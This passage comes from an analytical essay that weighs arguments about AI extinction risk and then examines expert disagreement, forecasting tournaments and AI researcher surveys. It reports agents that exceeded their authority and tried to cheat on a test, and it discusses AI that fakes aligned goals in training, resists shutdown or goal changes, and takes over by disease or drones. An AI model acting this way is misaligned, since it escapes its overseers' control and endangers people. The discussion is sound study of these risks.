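Alexander also cites evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander points out that Pinker has written about it himself. Researchers have found similar factors in rats, primates and birds. Alexander also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, on tests that range from grammar to software engineering.

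Alexander finishes by arguing that a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones. His example is a joke paper from 2017, in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not one thing: a snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any contents. Size is hard to compare in cases like these, but a cruise ship is still clearly bigger than a person.

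This refutes the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether such a machine is coming. A cruise ship counts as bigger than a person because it is larger in every dimension anyone cares about. Alexander accepts that today's AI systems don't yet exceed human abilities in this way, but argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually overtake people even at the things they are relatively bad at. He also grants that progress will level off at some point, and says that nobody has a compelling argument that this will happen just below human ability. That is a good reply to a sceptic who is sure of such a ceiling. But a common factor shows only that abilities have risen together so far, and someone who has no idea where the ceiling is shouldn't be confident that it is far above us either.

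None of this affects Pinker's remark about experiments. A brilliant mind can prove a theorem by thought alone, but it needs experiments to learn how a new drug behaves in the liver. This may only slow a superintelligence down, since it could run experiments or have people run them, but it still counts against scenarios in which a machine becomes unstoppable within days. Many of those scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement, an idea that I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, a record of emails with Pinker, raises the separate possibility of diminishing returns, where extra intelligence may add less and less beyond some point.

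A person can accept the first premise and still dismiss the conclusion. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued at times that something like human-level general AI may already be here. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and put it on a par with hostile aliens landing tomorrow, so he must be rejecting a later premise.

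### From thermostats to mining empires

A thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, but people don't fear it. Grace asks her readers to imagine a better thermostat that might open and close the windows. With much more work, it might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a vast mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The second premise is worrying only if AI systems end up some way along this spectrum.

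She lists three reasons to expect that they will. Goal-directed systems are useful because a customer can give them an objective and let them work out the strategy. Training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it to. Finally, according to *coherence arguments*, a system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to make itself more consistent.

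Her main objection is that "goal-directed" is vague. The clearest case of a goal-directed system is a *utility maximiser*, which always takes the action it expects to score highest on a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes. Many such systems would have a reason to seize every resource within reach, because almost any resource could raise the score a little. But perfect maximising takes more computation than any physical system could perform, so real machines only approximate it. A machine could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of reflexes ("if in the hallway, move north") without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidy.

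Commercial pressure can also discourage companies from building maximisers. If a maximiser with slightly wrong goals does terrible things, a weaker one will do annoying things, and customers will prefer a product that follows rules. She notes that employers often feel the same about staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

A system that tries to make its preferences coherent may not succeed. Grace imagines one whose preferences are circular: it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

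A defender of the premise can reply that a system doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. Humans aren't maximisers either, and Grace herself thinks they are enough like maximisers "to be alarming". The dispute depends on how close to a maximiser a system has to be before it is dangerous and how close the pressures will push it, and in 2022 nobody had measured either.

Grace described what the world would look like if her objection were right. Customers would mostly want systems like the GPT models of the day, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That part of her description has not held up. Singal describes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* how, by the autumn of 2026, many programmers had stopped writing code and instead supervised AI agents, some of which created further agents to help them. In July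 2026 OpenAI's agents went well beyond the authority the company had given them, and OpenAI learned of this only when an affected company told it.

The July incident supports the second premise, because the agents persistently pursued a goal in ways nobody had approved. It supports the third much less. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes the agents as trying to cheat on a test, which is a narrow, finite aim and very different from the mining empire.

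### Would its goals be deadly?

Two ideas support the third premise. One is that it is hard to give a machine the right goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. The other is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that nearly any final goal gives a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing its goals. For example, a system can't make paper clips or cure diseases if someone has switched it off.

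Grace gives an example of how this turns harmless goals into a conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A universe of red cubes could satisfy both. But each project might fail for lack of energy, so the two have a reason to fight over energy.

According to IT之家's summary, Pinker objects that the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. He is right that intelligence doesn't by itself make anyone want power. But instrumental convergence depends on the machine having some large, open-ended goal that other people's use of resources would hinder, not on a desire to dominate.

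One can therefore dispute whether AI systems would have open-ended goals. Someone who cares only about winning his current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to play better chess. Grace thinks people might train AI systems to care about the distant future, deliberately or by accident, but she sees limited commercial demand for such systems, since people make plans years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead.

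Grace's other objection is that slightly wrong goals may be good enough. Humans differ in their values, and most people can live in a world shaped by someone else's. An AI's goals could therefore differ somewhat from a person's own and still be acceptable, and the question is whether training gets them close enough. Yudkowsky once argued that value is fragile. He thought that if a description of what humans want left out boredom, the ideal future under that description might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that one could say the same of faces, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn to draw faces from examples don't leave out noses. A child drawing from memory does make that mistake, and so does a person writing down human values from memory, which is what some people in 2009 imagined AI developers would have to do.

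Language models are rather good at working out what people mean, which seems to me the most telling point against the older versions of the argument. Those versions describe an AI that takes instructions literally, as the god took Midas's wish.

But a machine can understand a value without acting on it. OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained why they ought to stay within their authority. Grace herself raises the worse possibility that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developers want until it is free to act on others. Developers could then learn nothing about its aims from its good behaviour in training. If that happens, she says, its values could be arbitrarily far from human ones, and the comparison with faces no longer helps.

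The disagreement over the third premise has narrowed to whether training produces the aims it appears to produce. Researchers can investigate that in existing systems, but it is harder to know whether their findings will hold for a system more capable than the people testing it.

### Müller and Cannon on the two senses of "intelligence"

Banks lend money. This river has two banks. So two things beside this river lend money. Both premises are true, but the argument fails because "bank" changes meaning between them.

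Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think something similar happens in the standard argument for AI risk. Their paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) is one of the few scholarly works that develop the sceptical position, as Swoboda and colleagues observe. It examines two of the argument's assumptions. The first is that AI may become so intelligent that humans lose control of it. The second, called the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a genius could care only about paper clips.

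They argue that "intelligence" has to mean *general* intelligence in the first assumption but means *instrumental* intelligence in the second. General intelligence is the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. Instrumental intelligence is skill in finding the means to a goal that one already has. If the meanings differ, the argument is invalid, and if a defender keeps to one meaning, one of the assumptions is false. A machine with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't surpass humans in the way the first assumption needs, and a machine with general intelligence could question whether making paper clips is worthwhile.

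The natural reply is to use the instrumental sense throughout and deny that this makes the first assumption false. Defeating humanity would take planning, persuasion and engineering, which are all ways of finding means to an end. A machine's ability to reflect on its goal would not necessarily prevent extinction, because the machine must judge the goal by some standard. If it cares only about paper clips, it may find nothing wrong with its goal.

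Müller and Cannon can answer that no such creature has ever existed. Every being known to have mastered science and politics can also question whether its aims are worthwhile, and perhaps the two abilities can't be separated. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But this would need to be shown, and it is hard to take for granted because clever people with monstrous aims can reflect on those aims as well as anyone, and some of them still keep them.

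The charge identifies a gap in careless statements of the argument. It is less damaging to the five premises above, because the third premise is about the goals that training will tend to produce. Orthogonality establishes at most that an intelligent machine could have deadly goals. A defender needs further evidence that such goals are likely, and if that evidence is good, the argument doesn't require every goal to be compatible with every level of intelligence. Müller and Cannon also concede that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

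### Could it win?

People who think a machine with deadly goals would defeat humans often argue that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. Grace thinks this explanation is mostly wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people built up before him, and from living among others who trade and cooperate with him.

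On this view, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human would add about as much to technology as one extraordinary scientist. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, whose intelligence his colleagues found almost mythical. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee power, since elephants are far more intelligent than gnats and have not conquered them. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust, and an AI system might have none of these.

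Grace partly answers her own objection by noting that AI systems can read most of what humans have written and may coordinate with one another better than humans do. The right comparison may therefore be between human society and a very large number of AI systems working together. If so, her objection is a reason to think an overnight takeover by a single machine is less likely, but it barely changes the likelihood of a slower loss of control.

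Even an AI that could seize control might have difficulty causing human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined three routes: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate overheating of the climate. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They couldn't show that AI would definitely create such a threat by any of these routes, but they couldn't rule it out. Killing everyone would be immensely hard because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread over nearly the whole planet. Nuclear war seemed the least likely of the three to cause extinction. An AI would also have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade or deceive people to avoid detection, and keep operating without human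 maintainers.

This is the most careful answer so far to Marcus's complaint that nobody explains how the last human dies. Sceptics can say that analysts looked for a conclusive route to extinction and didn't find one, while believers can say that "we could not rule it out" is an uncomfortable result when everyone's life is at stake.

The study is limited to deliberate attacks, whereas in the standard misalignment story people die because a machine uses the planet for other purposes. A system that kept covering farmland with factories for decades wouldn't need a plan for finding the survivors.

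Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his second reply to Alexander, opens with one of the two endings of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligent AI kills most people with engineered diseases in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Some stories about AI takeover give little attention to survivors, but here its writers recognized that a pandemic alone would not kill everyone. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. A vivid scenario isn't evidence for such an estimate, since each added detail makes the story less probable.

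### "Don't build one"

The fifth premise concerns people, and Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two popular arguments that bear on it. (They also discuss a third, which is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.)

The *checkpoints for intervention* argument is that humanity would have to pass a series of decision points before a superintelligence could threaten it. People would have to build the machine, hand it control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to turn it off. Anyone who reaches a checkpoint has an opportunity to intervene. So humans can prevent the disaster by deciding well. Pinker put it most briefly in *Enlightenment Now*, where he advised anyone worried about a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer simply not to build one. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive,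 asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.)

Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to the checkpoints after the machine exists. A superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, so it would probably find its own resources and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. They think the checkpoint before it exists is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

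Their reply about the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition. Unsurprisingly, humans could not control a machine that is better than they are at everything relevant to control, but the reply doesn't show that the first dangerous system will be like that. A system that is superb at programming but mediocre at deceiving people might fail at a checkpoint, and its failure would warn everyone.

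The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI was late to discover what its agents had done in July, which is a bad sign for anyone who relies, as Schmidt did, on humans noticing. But OpenAI later announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, as Singal reports, so a company with a great deal of money at stake did hold back. Still, withholding a model is easier than not building it, and one company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors.

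The argument also concludes only that humans *have the ability* to prevent extinction, which falls short of refuting the claim that people use it against. Almost everyone who warns about AI agrees that humans have this ability, since warning would otherwise be pointless. People can still reasonably ask whether humans will use it. Yudkowsky and Soares should find Pinker's advice especially easy to accept, since their book's title makes extinction conditional on someone building the AI, and they want nobody to build it.

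According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI is dangerous because people are ignorant, careless, greedy or malicious. If AI could not threaten our existence without these failings, then reducing them reduces the threat, and we have good reasons to reduce them anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues find the last step weak because a society can work on both human frailty and extreme scenarios, and may have to study those scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. They also see a dilemma in the first step. Suppose several research groups each act sensibly, but their results turn out to be dangerous in combination. If this case involves no human frailty, the premise is false. If it counts as frailty because every harm from technology does when traced back far enough, the advice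 to reduce frailty is correct but too general to act on.

They are right about the dilemma. Someone could accept the whole frailty argument and still agree with Hubinger about the probability of extinction, because careless people building a misaligned superintelligence would be an example of human frailty. Like the Los Angeles Times columnist's advice to watch the people in charge, the argument is about where to spend money and attention.

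### Other routes to the same end

Even if AI systems never had dangerous goals of their own, people could still use them to cause extinction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the possible routes. The second author is the Jacob Tsimerman who later recruited Gowers to his institute's advisory panel. *Omnicide*, in their usage, is an event that kills all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone involved intended to kill and, if so, who did. This gives five categories:

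- nobody intended it
- states intended it
- institutions such as companies intended it
- individuals intended it
- the AI itself intended it

Every possible case falls into at least one of these, and a case that fits several goes into the first that it matches.

In their unintended case, people gradually become unnecessary to the economy. Robots take over most work and gain legal rights, including the rights to own property and vote. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, food runs short, and humans have neither the money nor the votes to stop this. Those who protest violently die, and most of the rest starve. In the case involving states, governments hand their border defences to fleets of drones with fixed instructions for retaliation, and one automatic response sets off another until the war is global. In the case involving institutions, robotics companies and governments fight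 until one desperate company resorts to biological weapons.

The paper answers people who ask "But how?", and Critch and Tsimerman say they are not presenting these futures as inevitable. They don't estimate how likely any of them is. The five categories cover every case, but this doesn't make the total probability large, because one could divide a negligible risk the same way. "Almost all" is also a weaker condition than extinction. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people alive, and RAND's researchers would not count it as extinction.

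Even so, the classification includes risks that would remain if the third premise were refuted. The drones need only the aims their governments gave them, and the company's weapons do what the company wants. Someone who thinks, as Franzen does, that a superintelligent AI would value humanity has a reason to discount the last category and perhaps the first, but no reason to discount attacks by people who use weaker machines.

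In the table below, a *misalignment version* is one in which the AI's own unintended aims lead to the deaths. Many of the disputes are of more than one kind, because people often have to agree on what a word means before they can look for evidence.

| What people dispute | Kind of dispute | What follows if the sceptic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: whether AI will far exceed human ability | Empirical, with a conceptual question about what "intelligence" measures | Versions that need a superhuman system fail. Misuse of weaker AI remains. |
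| Premise 2: whether AI systems will pursue goals persistently enough to be dangerous | Empirical, once people agree on what "goal-directed" means | Most misalignment versions fail. Attacks that people direct remain. |
| Premise 3: whether training will give AI aims that people can live with | Empirical about how close the aims will be, and about values when one asks how close is close enough | Misalignment versions fail. If the sceptic shows only that acceptable aims are fairly likely, just the near-certain version fails. |
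| Premise 3: whether a highly intelligent system would revise bad goals | Conceptual, with an empirical part | Misalignment versions fail if such systems reliably adopt good goals. If the sceptic shows only that "intelligence" has two senses, versions that rely on that confusion fail. |
| Premise 4: whether AI could overpower human society | Empirical | Takeover versions fail. If the sceptic rules out only a rapid takeover, a slow loss of control remains. |
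| Premise 4: whether a catastrophe would kill every last person | Empirical about survivors, and about values when one asks how much worse extinction is than near-extinction | The extinction claim fails in every version. A claim about the deaths of almost everyone remains. |
| Premise 5: whether people will stop in time | Empirical, mostly about politics and business | The overall probability falls. The conditional claim that everyone dies *if* anyone builds a superintelligence remains. |
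| Whether to spend on human failings instead of superintelligence scenarios | About values and priorities, with an empirical part about what works | No version fails, because this is a dispute about resources. |

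## When disagreement is reasonable, and what expert disagreement about AI shows

A juror in a burglary trial takes careful notes and acts in good faith, but misunderstands the DNA evidence. A scientist has testified that one person in a thousand would match the sample, and the juror concludes that there is only one chance in a thousand that the defendant is innocent, even though about a thousand people in a city of a million would match. In a second trial, a juror decides that a man is guilty because he looks shifty, without considering that the police found the stolen goods in his garage, covered in his fingerprints. In a third, two jurors understand all the evidence but disagree about how much doubt counts as reasonable. They hear each other out, and neither would cheat to get the verdict she wants.

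Someone could call each of these people reasonable in a different sense. The note-taker thinks carefully, though his evidence doesn't support his conclusion. The juror next door has a conclusion that the evidence supports, despite thinking carelessly. The pair down the corridor are fair-minded toward people who disagree with them.

The word "reasonable" is just as ambiguous when applied to Evan Hubinger's estimate. People may be asking whether the evidence supports a figure above 10%, whether Hubinger has thought about it carefully, or whether a fair-minded citizen could believe it. Someone who thinks the number is far too high can still consider Hubinger careful and fair-minded.

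### Rawls and the burdens of judgment

The idea of fair-minded disagreement owes most to the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he asked how people who will never agree about religion or the good life can live together under fair laws. He called people *reasonable* if they offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms as long as others do, and accept that people who think just as honestly may reach different conclusions.

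Rawls explained why honest thinkers disagree by listing what he called the *burdens of judgment*:

- The evidence is complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter can weigh them differently.
- Concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
- People's experience of life shapes how they assess evidence, and their lives differ.
- There are often moral considerations of different kinds on both sides.
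- No society has room for every value, so it has to choose among them.

Most of these sources of disagreement apply to AI extinction risk. "Goal-directed" and "intelligent" are vague. A researcher who has watched language models improve every few months and a historian who has read about centuries of failed doomsday predictions will bring different expectations to the same facts.

A person can therefore believe or reject the extinction claim and be reasonable in Rawls's sense. But this standard is easy to meet, since a fair-minded person can hold a badly supported belief, and it doesn't determine what probability to assign to extinction. Rawls was thinking mainly of religious and moral outlooks. When citizens argue about the basic terms of their political life, he wanted them to rely on scientific findings only where those are not controversial, and the extinction claim is controversial.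 Believers and sceptics also owe each other a fair hearing, so a believer who assumes that every sceptic is in the pay of the industry fails Rawls's test, as does a sceptic who treats every believer as a member of a cult.

### Can the same evidence support 1% and 20%?

Suppose Ana puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 at 1%, and Ben puts it at 20%. They have read the same papers and talked to the same people. Could the evidence support both estimates?

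The philosopher Richard Feldman's *uniqueness thesis* holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any given claim. If he is right, and Ana and Ben disagree despite sharing all their evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it.

*Permissivists* hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Roger White argued against them in 2005 with a thought experiment. If the evidence in a murder trial permits a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty and equally permits her to believe that he is innocent, then instead of studying it she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, which is absurd because a belief from a random pill is no guide to whether he did it.

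Miriam Schoenfield, a permissivist, replies that what a person should believe depends on both her evidence and her standards for assessing it, such as how far she trusts analogies or how much weight she gives to simplicity. Someone who has such standards thinks they tend to lead to the truth. She would therefore refuse the pill, because it might leave her with a belief that her standards count against.

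This is a good answer to the pill, but it leaves open how many sets of standards are acceptable. A permissivist can still call some beliefs irrational, such as Ben's 20% if he got it from a film.

Permissivism is most plausible where data are scarce and nobody agrees on what to compare the case with, as with AI extinction. Ana may start from how rarely anything has come close to killing all humans, and Ben from what happened to many other species when humans arrived. The evidence doesn't obviously favour either starting point. Feldman's defenders can say there is still a single correct answer, but they can't tell Ana and Ben how to calculate it. So followers of both Feldman and Schoenfield should hesitate before calling either estimate irrational, and should ask how Ana and Ben reached them.

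### What two peers should do

An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed as oneself and as good at judging the question. In David Christensen's well-known example, friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less sure of her own answer and about equally confident in the two answers.

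Adam Elga agrees that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. He argues that if someone favoured her own answer whenever she and a peer disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she would conclude that she had probably been right in most of them and was therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly objects that this neglects the evidence the two people started with. If one friend added correctly and the other forgot the wine, the bill supports the first friend's answer, and it still does after they compare answers. Kelly still counts a peer's opinion as *higher-order evidence*, which means evidence about how reliable a judgement is, and he thinks people should weigh it together with the original evidence.

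The example of mental arithmetic supports Elga and Christensen's view because people often make mistakes in it that they find hard to notice. The case for AI extinction risk is laid out in steps that anyone can read, so Ana can ask Ben which premise he finds more convincing than she does, and why. If he has overlooked something, she has no reason to move halfway toward his view. If she still can't explain the difference after a long conversation, their disagreement looks more like the one over the restaurant bill.

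Suppose they do decide to give each other equal weight. They could take the ordinary average of their probabilities:

(0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105, or 10.5%

They could also average the *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Ana's odds are 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101, and Ben's are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

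√(0.0101 × 0.25) ≈ 0.050

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.050 / 1.050 ≈ 0.048, or about 5%. Two people who agree to treat each other as equals still have to choose between 5% and 10.5%.

The ordinary average makes sense if Ana and Ben think that one of them has the right number and have no idea which, so that 1% and 20% are equally likely to be right. But an ordinary average barely depends on how small the lower number is. If Ana had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the average would fall only from 10.5% to 10.0%, whereas the geometric method would give about 0.5%.

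The geometric method also works better with new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben learn something that they agree is four times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. This multiplies each person's odds by four. With geometric averaging, they get about 17% whether they combine their views before or after learning it. With ordinary averaging, they get 32% if they combine first and 27% if they combine afterwards, and it is hard to see why the order should matter.

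Both methods assume that the two opinions are the only information available. If Ana and Ben had separate evidence, each might have reason to move past the other's number rather than towards the middle. If Ben had copied his number from Ana's brother, it would add little to what her brother had already told her.

### Two attempts to close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, has twice brought people like Ana and Ben together to see whether their views would converge.

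The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, and were rewarded for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A fall in the world's population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. Months of discussion had changed few minds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent", which is the figure for the AI experts alone.

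In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, split into a concerned group, all experts on the subject, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Over the project the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

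If these two groups were Ana and Ben, the ordinary average of their final medians would be about 10%, and the geometric average of their odds would give 1.7%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. The institute expected one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

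The concerned group and the sceptics also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median forecast in each group was roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far ahead of humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

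Most of the gap disappeared when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a major fall in population or very low human well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' view that there is a real danger over that period. Much of the disagreement is therefore about this century, though the wider range of outcomes also explains some of the narrowing.

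The institute recruited the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their medians don't show how opinion divides among AI researchers or forecasters in general. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI, recommended a grant of $150,000 for the project. The project also took place before AI agents began working on their own for long stretches, and the same people might answer differently now.

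### Is the disagreement deep?

In most arguments, people share enough background beliefs to agree on what would settle the matter. In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin described *deep disagreements*, in which they don't. Even if the parties are unbiased, consistent and precise, and have cleared up every misunderstanding, they still disagree because their most basic principles clash. Fogelin's examples included abortion. He thought the parties could sometimes persuade each other, but not by rational argument, because they have no common ground to argue from.

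Some of the institute's findings fit this description. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) describes a related difference over the burden of proof. People who presume a new technology is safe until shown otherwise will be reassured by the same inconclusive evidence that alarms people who presume it is dangerous until shown to be safe.

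In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first released December 2025, revised September 2026) provide evidence to the contrary. They used language models to identify the premises behind opinions about AI that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They used the models to pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and, where a pair conflicted, to look for the premises on which the speakers disagreed. They also used them to separate *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

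| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is desirable) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Koçak and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover if one of them failed disastrously.

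If the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, experiments and events should eventually provide evidence about it, and it isn't much like the dispute over abortion. But podcast guests are an unusual sample. Speakers also leave many premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers approved nearly all of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, but they checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later sorting of disagreements.

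The classification also has no category for standards of evidence. If one guest distrusts long theoretical arguments and another relies on them, the language models would probably record a disagreement about a cause or a forecast, even though the guests actually disagree about what counts as a good reason to believe a forecast. That disagreement remained among the institute's participants after weeks of discussion.

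So the two sides differ little about values, since hardly anyone on either side is relaxed about extinction. They differ more deeply about method, though even that disagreement is less fixed than the ones Fogelin describes. People can check how well many-step arguments have predicted other things, and a run of successes or failures should change minds on both sides, although this could take longer than anyone would like.

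### What AI researchers answered

Katja Grace, who outlined the extinction argument, has also led four large surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

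AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The phrase after "or" makes the question broader than the extinction claim, because people who permanently lost all influence over their future could still be alive. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence that the share is low. Speakers often leave out that phrase. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this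 technology kills us all". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 survey had also left it out.

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three wordings of its question about AI disasters. The first covers future AI advances in general, the second adds a limit of 100 years, and the third covers only disasters that result from humans being unable to control AI. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control wording and 5% for the general one. These answers are inconsistent for the group as a whole, because every disaster caused by loss of control is also a disaster caused by AI. No individual was inconsistent, since each saw only one wording. But describing how something might happen seems to make it feel more likely, which was Pinker's complaint about vivid scenarios. In their journal article on the 2023 survey,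 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

Wording affected the 2024 answers about timing even more. According to Portfolio, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The definitions differ, but AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

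The format of a question may also affect the answers. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, people saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who means one in a million but wants to type a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply is sensible, but if a change of format can affect anyone's estimates this much, the answers are probably closer to rough impressions than to calculations.

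### Who answered, and who is an expert?

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not take part. If worried researchers were much more willing to respond, the median would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Very few people dropped out after starting. Most usefully, AI Impacts looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that result by responding in large numbers.

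But the same finding makes the figure weaker as expert testimony. If people who have barely considered a question give the same median answer as everyone else, that answer may not depend much on their expertise.

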